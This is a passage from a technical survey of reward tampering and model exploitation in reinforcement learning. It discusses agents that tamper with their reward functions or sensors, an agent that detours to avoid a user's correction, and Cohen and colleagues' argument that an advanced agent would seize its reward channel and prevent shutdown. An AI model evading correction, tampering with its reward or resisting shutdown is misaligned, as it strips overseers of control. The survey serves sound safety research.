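Two tiles on the grid hold the numbers a and b, and stepping on a tile switches its number between −1 and +1. At the start, a = −1 and b = +1. The user stands on a third tile, directly in the agent's path, so avoiding the user takes a detour. If the agent walks over that tile, the user corrects the numbers to a = +1 and b = −1, as the designer intends.

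A standard reinforcement learning agent scores each future step with the numbers that will be in force at that step. The alternative is current-reward-function optimisation, which scores every future step with the numbers in force now. If sₜ is the state at step t and θₜ stands for the two numbers at that step, an agent planning at step k maximises one of these sums over future steps:

- standard: the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ)
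- current-reward-function: the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ)

An agent of the second type will pursue different goals if the numbers change. It can either predict that its later actions will serve the new goals or plan as if it will always pursue its present ones.

The grid has one diamond and two rocks. Suppose the goal area has room for all three. The table shows each agent's initial prediction of the reward per step once the objects are in place. The last column uses the intended numbers and the objects that actually end up in the goal area.

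| First the agent... | Then it gathers... | Standard agent predicts | Anticipating agent predicts | Ignoring agent predicts | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoids the user and switches a to +1 | everything | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| avoids the user and both switches | the rocks | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| walks over the user, avoids the switches | the diamond | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The standard agent tampers because 3 is the highest number in its column. The anticipating agent has no reason to switch a, since the diamond would lower its reward by 1 under its current reward function. But it also predicts that the user would turn it into an agent that keeps rocks out, so it takes the detour to avoid this and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues count this kind of evasion as tampering too. This agent does worst of the three by the designer's measure, because it protects a reward function that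 was wrong from the start.

The ignoring agent expects to gather two rocks whatever happens to the numbers, so it has no reason to take a detour. It walks over the user, who corrects the numbers. It then plans with the corrected numbers and gathers the diamond. Its indifference is also a drawback, because if a switch had been in its path instead of the user, it would have stepped on the switch just as readily and pursued whatever goal resulted.

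### When the guarantees fail

Everitt and colleagues prove that the anticipating agent's only incentive regarding its reward function is to preserve it, and that the ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its own. Both results require the reward function to be private, meaning that nothing in the environment responds to it directly. If others can read the agent's code, the agent may benefit from rewriting its goals to convince them that it will cooperate.

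Both also require the reward for a step to depend only on the state at that step, not on which reward function is in use at the time. If a designer added a bonus for running the latest version of the reward program, this condition would no longer hold, and the agent would have a reason to change the program.

The result for the anticipating agent also requires that the reward function reveal nothing about how the environment will behave. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction. The ignoring agent doesn't need this condition if it plans as though it will never observe its later reward functions.

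The better design depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental damage to the reward function or about being unable to correct it. Some learning algorithms may already behave like one design or the other. Work that Everitt and colleagues cite suggests that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, anticipate changes. Q-learning, which learns as if the agent will act optimally from the next step on, may ignore them.

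Everitt and colleagues trace the idea of scoring futures with the current reward function to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing "Gödel machines", programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. To stop such a program from rewriting its goal, he made it judge simulated futures by its current goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will protect their goals, which is true of the anticipating agent but not of the ignoring one. Daniel Dewey's 2011 version of the scoring method applies a utility function to the agent's whole history of actions and observations.

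### Learning the goal without steering it

An agent that scores futures with its current reward function cannot prepare for corrections it has not yet received. In uninfluenceable learning, the agent instead expects to learn more about its goal but cannot choose what it will learn. On average, it ends up with the same reward function whatever it does.

One version, direct learning, treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Suppose that on the grid the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants rocks or diamonds. Gathering rocks right away is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0 per step. Going to the user first, then gathering the right objects, is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. The agent therefore goes to the user as soon as it can. It gains nothing from a switch, because it learns nothing about what the user wants from a number that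 it changed itself.

Direct learning still gives the agent an incentive to get more information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that it could lead an agent to interrogate its user by force. A more basic difficulty is that the agent needs a rule linking the user's feedback to what the user wants, and the designer has to supply it. The agent can't learn this rule from data because it never observes the intended reward. A common rule assumes that users act more or less rationally towards their goals, which may not hold for feedback the agent has corrupted. With a wrong rule, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

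The other version scores plans with the reward function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. An agent that has learned how the user sets the numbers can predict that they would be a = +1 and b = −1. The designer doesn't have to supply a rule about feedback, but the agent has to predict how the user would behave in a situation that didn't happen. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy. Both versions can take a lot of computation.

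Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn its goal in an uninfluenceable way but ignore possible changes to the learning process, so the user could still replace that process if it went wrong.

### What Dreamer and MuZero would predict

Dreamer and MuZero train their reward predictors on logged rewards, so they learn to predict whatever the reward function in use at the time gave. By this classification they are standard agents, but how they would act given a chance to tamper depends on what their logs contain.

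Suppose a Dreamer or MuZero agent has practised on the grid without ever touching a switch or meeting the user. Every entry in its log fits the rule that each rock adds 1 and each diamond subtracts 1. If it has learned only this rule, it predicts a reward of 1 for having everything in the goal area, even after stepping on the switch for a, and the current reward function would give the same score. The agent behaves as if it used current-reward-function optimisation, but only because it doesn't know what the switch does. Its predictor might instead give an arbitrary number for the switch's tile, which the agent has never visited. If that number were high, the agent would head for the switch because of a model error.

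If everything is already in the goal area when the agent accidentally steps on the switch, the observed reward jumps from 1 to 3 and stays there. Training then pushes the predictor towards 3 for this sequence of events. To fit that reward, the model's internal state has to encode whether the agent has touched the switch. MuZero's hidden states can omit anything that does not affect reward, value or policy, but the settings of the reward function affect all three.

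Dreamer can then practise using the switch in imagination. Even if the accident happened only once, many imagined trajectories can start nearby, and each one that reaches the switch earns the higher reward. Before the accident, MuZero's policy prior would have kept the search away from the switch, because the agent had never used it. Afterwards, the higher rewards enter the value targets directly, the search favours the switch, and the prior learns to favour it too. One accident may not be enough to teach either agent this reliably, but both are trained on the extra reward in the same way as on any other.

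A designer could try to prevent this by scoring imagined states with the current reward program instead of a learned predictor. If the program reads camera images, it could run on the images that Dreamer's decoder reconstructs, though errors in those images could affect the scores. MuZero has no decoder, so such a program could not run on its imagined states. The value estimates would also need to be learned from the current program's scores, because a critic that has learned from tampered rewards would still lead the agent to the switch.

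Dreamer 4 comes closer to using a fixed function, because it learns its reward predictor from recordings and then freezes it before the policy practises. Tampering with the real reward program after that would not change the scores the policy trains on. This protection holds only if the recordings contain no profitable tampering. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that learn while in use. They expect many of their results to carry over to offline training but leave the details to later work.

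### The self-modification tile in AIXIjs

It is easy to demonstrate what a standard agent does when it does know about such a switch. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable model of its environment and plans for the most reward. No computer can run AIXI, but *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a program that runs small approximations of it in a web browser.

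In one demonstration, the agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it modify its own sensors so that every later reward is the largest whole number JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it looks for the dispenser until the self-modification tile is within six steps, then goes straight to that tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful, since every action brings the same reward.

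The agent set off for the tile before ever visiting it, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. The demonstration therefore does not show how an agent would discover such an effect for itself. The short planning horizon delayed the tampering only while the agent happened to be far from the tile.

### Satisfaction or the number entered?

An agent like AIXI might learn to control its reward without an accident or a hint from its programmer. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) points out that one of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so AIXI would probably come to believe it. If there were a way to take permanent control of the reward, AIXI would find it and use it.

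In 2022 Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne made a similar argument about advanced agents in general, in a paper titled *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen explains it in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose an operator regularly enters a number between 0 and 1 to show how satisfied they are, and the agent receives this number as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

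- reward is the operator's satisfaction
- reward is the number entered

As long as the operator reports honestly and nobody interferes, the two hypotheses predict the same rewards, so more data of this kind can't separate them. If the agent starts out 99% sure that reward is satisfaction, it will still be 99% sure after a million honest ratings. To find out which hypothesis is right, it has to make their predictions differ, for instance by entering a number itself. The reward would then match that number, and the agent would drop the satisfaction hypothesis.

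Whether this experiment is worthwhile depends on the agent's planning horizon. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.7 per step, controlling the number would yield 1, and running the experiment means losing one unit of reward. If the agent assigns the number hypothesis a probability of 1%, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 for each remaining step, so the experiment is worthwhile if the horizon is longer than 333 further steps. At a probability of one in a billion, the horizon would have to be longer than three billion steps.

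The full argument has six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs experiments that are worth their cost.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the intended hypothesis.
4. Experiments are cheap.
5. With a wide enough range of actions, it is probably possible to take lasting control of the reward.
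6. An agent that plans far better than people would win if they tried to stop it.

Under the last two premises, tampering leads to catastrophe. An agent that edited a number in memory would expect people to notice and shut it down, so it would have to make sure that nobody could. It would keep using resources to remove ever smaller risks to its reward, including resources that people need to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

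Cohen accepts that some agents fall outside the argument. The third premise fails for a program that plays chess, because the hypothesis "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than one about a computer on planet Earth. The fourth premise fails for a myopic agent, because an experiment uses up too much of the time it cares about.

Cohen and colleagues had earlier proposed BoMAI, an agent that relies on myopia. It works in a sealed room with an operator and maximises reward only until the operator opens the door to leave. It can't affect the outside world before then, and afterwards it has no reward left to gain. As Africa and Ting proved, myopia doesn't prevent manipulation that increases reward immediately, so BoMAI could still flatter or deceive the operator for a better rating. Cohen regards this as bad but not disastrous.

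### Would an agent run the experiment?

One possible remedy is to stage tampering during training and press a button that tells the agent to disregard the reward. Cohen replies that these examples also fit the hypothesis that reward is the number entered unless someone has pressed the button. Enough such complications might make the unwanted hypothesis too implausible for the agent to consider. He would like researchers to study this possibility.

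Alex Turner and others object that training on reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward. Byrnes's robot wants the pad, so it has no reason to find out whether its reward comes from the pad or from a memory register. Cohen answers that a generally useful agent has to work out what counts as success in each new task. It must therefore treat some observation, such as a game score or a user's "perfect, that's great", as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation.

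This reply is strong for an assistant that gets a new task every hour but weaker for a robot trained to park. Even for the assistant, treating praise as evidence is different from pursuing praise. A direct learner also treats feedback as evidence, and it gains nothing by faking that feedback. Cohen argues that agents which infer goals from human behaviour face the same ambiguity, since they could conclude that people's goal is to have human-like actions recorded on a certain machine. He concedes that an agent might be more likely to dismiss this hypothesis from the start.

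Another objection is that evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet most people don't pursue it directly. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and selects only on real lives, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A learning algorithm with a world model can train a policy on imagined situations before they occur, so it can remove behaviour that would fail to collect reward in them.

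If Cohen is right, training in imagination makes agents more likely to pursue reward itself. But the rewards in imagined situations come from the reward model, and real data has not settled whether reward depends on satisfaction or on the number entered. If the model has learned to predict satisfaction, imagined tampering gets little reward, and training discourages it. If the model has learned to predict the number entered, training teaches the agent to tamper.

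Current-reward-function optimisation avoids the ambiguity when the reward function is a program, because the agent can run a copy of it on each predicted future. It doesn't help in the same way when the reward is an operator's rating. No one has the code for the operator's judgement, so the agent has to learn a model of it from past ratings, which fit both hypotheses.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that would not tamper with its reward signal even if it suspected that doing so would increase its reward. The agent selects its world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

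Suppose the agent assigns 97% probability to a model in which entering its own number earns 1 per step, and 3% to a model in which doing so ends all reward forever. Honest work earns 0.7 per step in both. An agent that averages over its models expects 0.97 from tampering, so it tampers. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps only the first model and also tampers. With β = 0.98, it keeps both models, so its worst-case value for tampering is 0 and it works honestly.

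Until somebody tampers, the model in which tampering is fatal makes the same predictions as the true model, so experience cannot rule it out. The 2022 argument uses the same kind of ambiguity to show that an agent would want to experiment, but here the ambiguity discourages the experiment, because nobody has tried out a false rating before either.

Cohen and Hutter prove this for any event that a model in the agent's class can detect. The designer doesn't need to know what the event is. If it has never happened, the agent will not be the one to cause it, with a probability of at least

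1 − (1−β)/(c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true model, and c is its initial probability for the model with the fatal event, divided by w. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. A long initial period in which a human mentor chooses every action can raise w considerably.

An agent this cautious would hardly explore, so it hands control to the mentor when every plan has a worst-case value of 0, and sometimes when it estimates that the mentor might do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. It can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

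The proof assumes that the true model is one of those the agent considers. No computer could run the agent with a set of models large enough to make that assumption realistic, and Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as a guide for practical approximations. The guarantee also covers only unprecedented events. If the agent's history already includes a harmless false rating, as the grid agent's log included a profitable step on the switch, that history rules out the model in which the first false rating is fatal.

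## False observations and rewards computed from beliefs

An agent that cannot change its reward function can still feed it false information, as the robot does when it holds a photograph of the pad over its camera. Scoring futures with the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because that function would reward the photograph too. One proposed remedy is to compute reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of from its sensor data. The agent then gains nothing by showing its camera a false image, but it may gain by reaching beliefs that the reward function scores incorrectly.

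### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied an extreme form of input tampering. They introduced the delusion box, a device between the agent and the world that lets the agent rewrite its own observations. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program d to the box. The world returns an observation o, and the agent receives d(o). They asked how four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI, would use the box.

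| Agent | What gives it utility | What it makes the box show |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward number in its observations | A reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal seeker | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Those observations, at once |
| Prediction seeker | Predicting its next observation correctly | A sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | Observations that rule out hypotheses about the world | The world's own observations, most of the time |

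An agent may try to use the box before it is certain that the box exists. A reinforcement learner that expects an average reward of r̄ from honest work will try the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. For r̄ = 0.5, that threshold is 67%. The goal seeker needs much less evidence because it halves the value of its goal for every step of delay. If the robot needs ten real moves to reach the pad but only one doctored observation to see it, a probability above 1 in 512 is enough.

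The knowledge seeker has little use for the box because the box shows it only what its own program produces. These observations can confirm that the box exists but not which of many possible worlds is outside it. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may suit a general AI best. Their informal arguments show only that an ideal knowledge seeker would not consistently use the box. The design also leaves the original problem unsolved, since a robot that seeks knowledge has no particular reason to park on a pad.

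According to LessWrong (2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau add that such a reinforcement learner can falsify the reward number and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it can still see and plan. Suppose the world can also alter the agent's code, and any altered version would earn nothing. The agent then gets full reward for exactly as long as its code stays unaltered, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker face a harder choice, because they have to replace what they see and would no longer notice a threat. A goal seeker might first seek safety, by hiding or eliminating threats, and only then use the box.

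### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should first infer a model of the world from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. The idea was inspired by dogs that were out of sight in the kitchen. Their owner wants them to be happy and uses a mental picture of the house to judge whether they are. A film about happy dogs would not change that judgement, because the owner knows that films are make-believe.

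In one of Hibbard's examples, the world picks a bit at random, keeps it for four steps and then picks again. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its last action matched the bit. It normally observes the bit, but it can choose to observe any value instead. An agent that keeps observing the bit knows it in advance on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages 0.875. An agent that overwrites its observations has to guess every time and averages 0.5. If the utility function compared the action with the observation instead of the bit, the agent could make the two match every time and average 1.

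The same reasoning applies to the photograph. A robot whose model includes cameras and photographs predicts that after two moves it will be somewhere on the floor with a covered lens. The utility computed from that prediction is 0, so the robot chooses the doorway route, which is worth 0.39.

Hibbard shows this in two examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. In both examples, the world is partly random, so the agent has to keep observing it. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would neither gain nor lose by blinding itself.

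A more practical limit is that the designer has to state the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests writing a specification, such as a description and photographs of a person whose health the agent should protect, and having the agent match it to something in the model. The agent may find no match or the wrong one, and the model itself may be wrong. In a 2013 note, Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. Here Hibbard treats model errors as accidents, but a planner that compares thousands of futures tends to find any error that raises its score, and there are more errors to find when utility is computed from the model.

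### What happens when the model changes

Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea for agents that summarise their past in a belief state. A belief-based reward function takes this belief state as input instead of the latest observation. Their test case is a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its lens. A standard agent covers its whole view with the pictures and walks to the goal area. The agent can also clear its lens, and a model trained to predict what it would then see has to keep track of where the real diamond is. A reward function computed from this part of the belief state would not be affected by the pictures.

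They also consider a reward function that takes the complete record of actions and observations as input. In principle it can prevent input tampering by rewarding only an agent that has followed one approved course, which in this grid is a step up, a step right and then a stop. But a designer who knew the right course could program it directly. A belief state contains no more information than the record, but it is shorter and holds everything the agent uses to plan.

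Belief-based reward has its own complication, because two models can encode the same belief differently. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that it is on the pad. One model may store this as (0.9, 0.1), listing the on-pad probability first, and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number returns 0.9 under one model and 0.1 under the other, although nothing in the room has changed. Under the second model, it would reward the robot for staying off the pad. Ordinary training or tampering can change the encoding in this way.

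As with changes to the reward function, an agent's response to changes in its model depends on whether it anticipates or ignores them. An agent that anticipates them may try to preserve its current model, or to ensure that the reward function changes to match any new one. It could have a reason to avoid experiences that would correct its mistakes, if those experiences would also retrain its encoder. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that ignores changes to its model has no incentive to influence its future models, provided the reward function is fixed and nothing in the environment responds directly to the model.

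The result solves input tampering only if the reward function can correctly determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Everitt and colleagues warn that otherwise the agent may game the reward function by entering belief states that the function evaluates incorrectly.

### A correct belief that the reward function misreads

Textbook theory avoids misreading by giving every part of a belief a fixed meaning. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) explains that the reward for a belief is then the average reward over the possible states, weighted by the probability the agent gives each one. If the robot gives a 1% probability to being on the pad, its reward is 0.01. In a learned belief state, nobody chose what the numbers mean, so the designer has to train a second network or formula to read them.

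Suppose the robot's belief state consists of two numbers. Unknown to the designer, x is the probability that the robot is on the pad, and y is the probability that something covers the lens. The designer labels a thousand belief states from ordinary runs and fits the formula

reward = w₁x + w₂y

The labels set w₁ to 1. But nothing covered the lens in those runs, so y was always 0 and the labels had no effect on w₂. It therefore keeps its random starting value, say 0.8.

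When the robot considers the photograph, it correctly predicts that after two moves its belief state will be (0, 1), meaning it is not on the pad and the lens is covered. The formula gives this belief a reward of 0.8. After one step of discounting, the plan is worth 0.72, compared with 0.39 for the doorway. The robot therefore covers its lens, even though the photograph doesn't fool it and its dynamics model and belief contain no errors.

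This resembles model exploitation, because a learned function is wrong at inputs for which it has no data. In an earlier case of model exploitation, Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller learned to steer its model's hidden state to where fireballs did not form. But real experience would correct the model's error about the wall, and it does not correct this one. The formula that misreads the covered lens is the robot's reward function, so this is reward hacking by the definitions used here. When the robot covers the lens, it expects 0.8 and receives 0.8, so repeating the plan never produces a prediction error.

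Only a new label from outside can correct the formula. If the designer notices the covered lens and labels that belief state 0, refitting sets w₂ to 0 as well. But a real network's belief state has far more than two numbers, and ordinary runs leave many combinations of them untested.

A reward function also can't depend on information that the belief state lacks. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations encourages it to track progress on a task only if some later observation could reveal that progress. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests this in tasks where an agent must steer a machine with a few hidden states into a particular state. The agent sees every symbol the machine emits and could infer the state from them. Earning the reward and representing the state did not always go together. Training the network to predict recovered the state only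 as the observations became more informative about it.

### Beliefs that rise without progress

The robot under the photograph held a correct belief. A belief can also become false by itself, and an agent rewarded for that false belief would have a reason to encourage the error.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, give a clean example. A mining robot has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but it can't tell gold from worthless pyrite. It believes that a certain cell has a 30% chance of yielding gold. One way to update its belief treats every dig as an independent chance, so after k digs in that cell the robot's confidence that it has gold is

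1 − 0.7^k

The computed probability is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. The true probability stays at 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does.

In training, agents that used this rule did dig in the same cell repeatedly. In another task, an agent had to make sure a kitchen was clean before leaving the house. Each chore had a small chance of needing no work, and the rule applied that chance again at every step, so the agent's belief that the chores were done rose as it waited. The agent often waited in the hallway and never entered the kitchen.

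These agents were rewarded during training for real gold and real cleaning, so although they acted on bad beliefs, they had no incentive to produce them. With a belief-based reward, ten digs in one cell would have earned almost the full reward for gold. Li and colleagues largely solved the problem by taking account of such links. In the mining task, the robot updated its belief only on the first dig in each cell, and it then dug in several different cells. In the other tasks, a trained network estimated progress from the whole history. In every task, agents using these methods did about as well as agents that were told the truth.

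*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a false belief that comes from imitation rather than from a faulty sensor. A model learns to open a padlock with a 15-bit code from recordings of experts who know the code. The first ten bits never change, but the last five are random, so the model can only guess them. Because the experts always enter the right code, the model treats its own guess as evidence that it has entered the right code too. The paper's remedy is to train the model further on its own output, where guesses can be wrong.

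In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give an agent extra reward based on a belief about how far a task has progressed. Their method keeps updating this belief using unreliable event detectors. It performed about as well as methods that started from a handwritten description of the task, and better than a recurrent network without one. Rewarding beliefs can therefore help an agent learn. The extra reward supplements the reward for the task, which limits how much reward a false belief can produce, and the method revises its description of the task when a run doesn't fit.

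Capping an internal reward does not make it safe. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave agents a signal for how well their needs were met, with a provable limit on the total reward it could give, and let them reset it themselves. In both tasks, the agents finished with their needs met but the task unsolved. Solving the task would have produced more reward at every setting the researchers checked, so the agents had failed to learn the best available policy. They also did worse than agents without the signal. Adding a modest penalty for resetting the signal restored task performance.

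### Training a reward function on hidden states

Dreamer has predicted reward from a hidden state since its first version (*Dream to Control*, 2019), but its reward model learns from rewards from the environment. A belief-based design in Hibbard's sense has no such outside reward to check its predictions against.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, come closer to it. They trained a car-racing agent without any reward from the game:

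1. A world model learns from recorded drives that contain no rewards.
2. A person drives inside the model for a few minutes, and deliberately visits unsafe places such as the grass.
3. The person watches pairs of short clips from these imagined drives, marks any that are unsafe, and otherwise picks the better one.
4. A reward model learns from these answers, with the world model's hidden and memory states as its input.
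5. In the real game, a planner tries out random action sequences in the world model and follows the one with the highest predicted reward.

The reward model gives each clip a total R, the sum of its rewards over the clip. It predicts that the person will prefer clip 0 to clip 1 with probability

e^(R₀) / (e^(R₀) + e^(R₁))

If the person prefers clip 0 only because the car goes faster, the training label is, for example, 0.75, and the best fit is a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, between the two totals. If clip 1 is unsafe, the label can be 1. No finite difference fits that label perfectly, so training keeps pushing the totals apart. This makes the reward model favour safety over speed. In tests with real users, the safety answers could make the car drive more safely, though sometimes it performed worse.

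Driving badly on purpose also addresses the problem with the covered lens, because it adds labelled examples of states that a careful driver would never reach. The world model stays fixed after training, so the encoding that the reward model takes as input does not change.

The person labels images that a decoder draws from the hidden state, while the reward model scores the hidden state itself. If two hidden states produce the same image, the person can't tell them apart, but the reward model can still score them differently. The planner uses those scores to choose among many imagined futures. Kazantzidis and colleagues measure returns and crash rates in the real game. These show how well the car drives, but not whether a failure came from the reward model scoring a hidden state wrongly or from an ordinary prediction error.

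### Treating the reward as evidence

A designer could let the agent infer its goal from the reward signal instead of having people label hidden states. An agent that can manipulate the signal might then manipulate its own conclusions about its goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a rule to prevent this.

In their model, a person looks at the state s of the world and gives the reward u(s), where u is the true utility function, which the agent doesn't know. The agent receives d(u(s)), where the self-delusion function d represents whatever the agent has done to its sensors in that state. If the agent hasn't tampered with them, d leaves the reward unchanged, but if it has rigged a sensor to show 1, d turns every reward into 1.

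For each state the agent makes two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensor will show the reward r. C(r | s) is the probability, on its present beliefs about u, that the state is really worth r. Everitt and Hutter assume that the two agree when the sensors are honest. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that might follow. The designer does not need to list which actions count as tampering.

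Suppose a chess agent believes that losing is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Without the rule, the agent would lose on purpose and rig its sensor to show 1. It would value this plan at 1 because it would then conclude that losing is good. The rule excludes the plan because a reward of 1 has a probability of 100% under B but 1/3 under C. Losing with an unrigged sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

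Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule the agent values each action by the utility it expects from the resulting state, given what it already believes about u. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't plan to learn something convenient. In their analogy, deciding to look inside a fridge should not change anyone's belief that it contains milk, although seeing the milk should.

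The rule does not exclude every rigged sensor. It allows a sensor stuck at 0 in the neutral position, since both utility functions give 0 there, but the agent gains nothing from it. In a small experiment with 20 states, a standard agent always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the agent that followed the rule could choose only states with unrigged sensors.

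The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires B and C to match exactly wherever the sensors are accurate, and the designer has to know at least a few such states to set this up. Two learned networks will rarely match exactly, so a designer would have to allow some tolerance, and a planner might find tampering that fits within it. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much mismatch their result can withstand.

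They also raise an objection that applies to Hibbard's proposal. An agent's sensors are part of the world, so a utility function over states of the world can assign value to a rigged sensor. One possible utility function values whatever the sensor shows, and it fits every reward the agent could receive, whether or not the sensor has been rigged. If the agent initially gives this function enough weight, it still has a reason to tamper with the sensor. Cohen and colleagues' agent faces the same ambiguity when it can't tell whether its reward is the operator's satisfaction or the number entered.

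Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest restricting the agent to utility functions that add up the value of many small parts of the world, so that the sensors contribute little to the total. This works only if the agent's internal state is laid out roughly like the world, with the sensors confined to a small part of it. Training a network to predict observations does not guarantee such a layout.

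## Methods that limit model exploitation, and where they fail

Raising the sampling temperature made the imagined Doom game harder to exploit, and a policy prior keeps MuZero's search close to familiar moves. Most other defences estimate where the model is likely to be wrong, then limit what the agent can gain there. These defences have improved agents in simulation and on real robots. But the estimate usually comes from the same data as the model, so it can miss the model's errors.

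### Several models instead of one

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated swimming robot inside a single learned model. The robot's predicted return kept rising while its real return fell. They then replaced the model with an ensemble of networks, trained separately on the same data to learn the same dynamics. Each network started from different random weights and went through the data in a different order. The predictions of such networks tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce.

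At every imagined step, the algorithm picks one network from the ensemble at random to predict the next state. After every five policy updates, it also tests the policy in each network separately. If the policy has improved in fewer than 70% of the networks, and a few more updates don't help, the algorithm stops and collects new real data.

Suppose the grid robot has five networks, and only one of them wrongly predicts a clear path through the wall. A policy that keeps pushing right gets through as soon as that network is used to predict a move. Each failed push delays the robot by only one move, so the straight route scores 0.52, compared with 0.39 for the doorway. If only one network in twenty is wrong, the straight route scores 0.25, which is less than the doorway. The 70% rule helps even with five networks, because switching to the straight route improves the score in only one of them.

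Kurutach and colleagues found that performance on simulated robots kept improving as they increased the number of networks from one to 5, 10 and 20. Their method matched model-free algorithms while using about a hundredth of the real data. Averaging the networks' predictions worked less well, and the policy still overfitted on the half-cheetah. The average is itself a single model, with fixed errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

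The ensemble does not protect against errors that all its networks share. For example, all twenty may learn from the robot's log that the path through the wall is clear.

### Short trajectories from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, combined an ensemble with short imagined trajectories that branch off from logged states. This is the MBPO algorithm. They proved a bound that, after simplification, reads

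real return ≥ imagined return − 2r_max × [γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + kε_m/(1−γ)]

Here k is the number of imagined steps and r_max is the largest possible reward per step. ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the new policy. As k increases, the first term shrinks because longer trajectories show more of what the new policy would do, while the second grows because each step adds model error. Another imagined step improves the bound as long as γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m.

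With γ = 0.9, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, the best rollout length is seven steps. If r_max is 1, the bound at that length allows an error of 16.6, but the return can't exceed 10, so the bound is useful for choosing a length but not as a guarantee. Under a stricter version, which uses only the model's error under the old policy, the best length is zero. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the error grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly when the model had more data, which justified rollouts of a few steps.

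On a one-legged hopping robot, policies did best when the length of the model-generated trajectories increased from 1 to 15 steps during training, though single-step trajectories kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200 steps, but policies trained on trajectories that long did worse. Predicted and real returns were correlated on this task, and on the other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. This is good evidence that the policies did not exploit the model in these runs, though the ensemble may be part of the reason.

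As with Dreamer, short trajectories don't remove an error close to a logged state, such as the missing wall. They also leave the value function to estimate most of the return, which caused the edge-of-reach failures. The safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* limits how far ahead rewards count, whereas MBPO limits only how far the model has to predict.

### A penalty for uncertainty

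An agent that learns from a fixed log can't correct its model by trying things out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore added a penalty to MBPO. The agent maximises

r − λu

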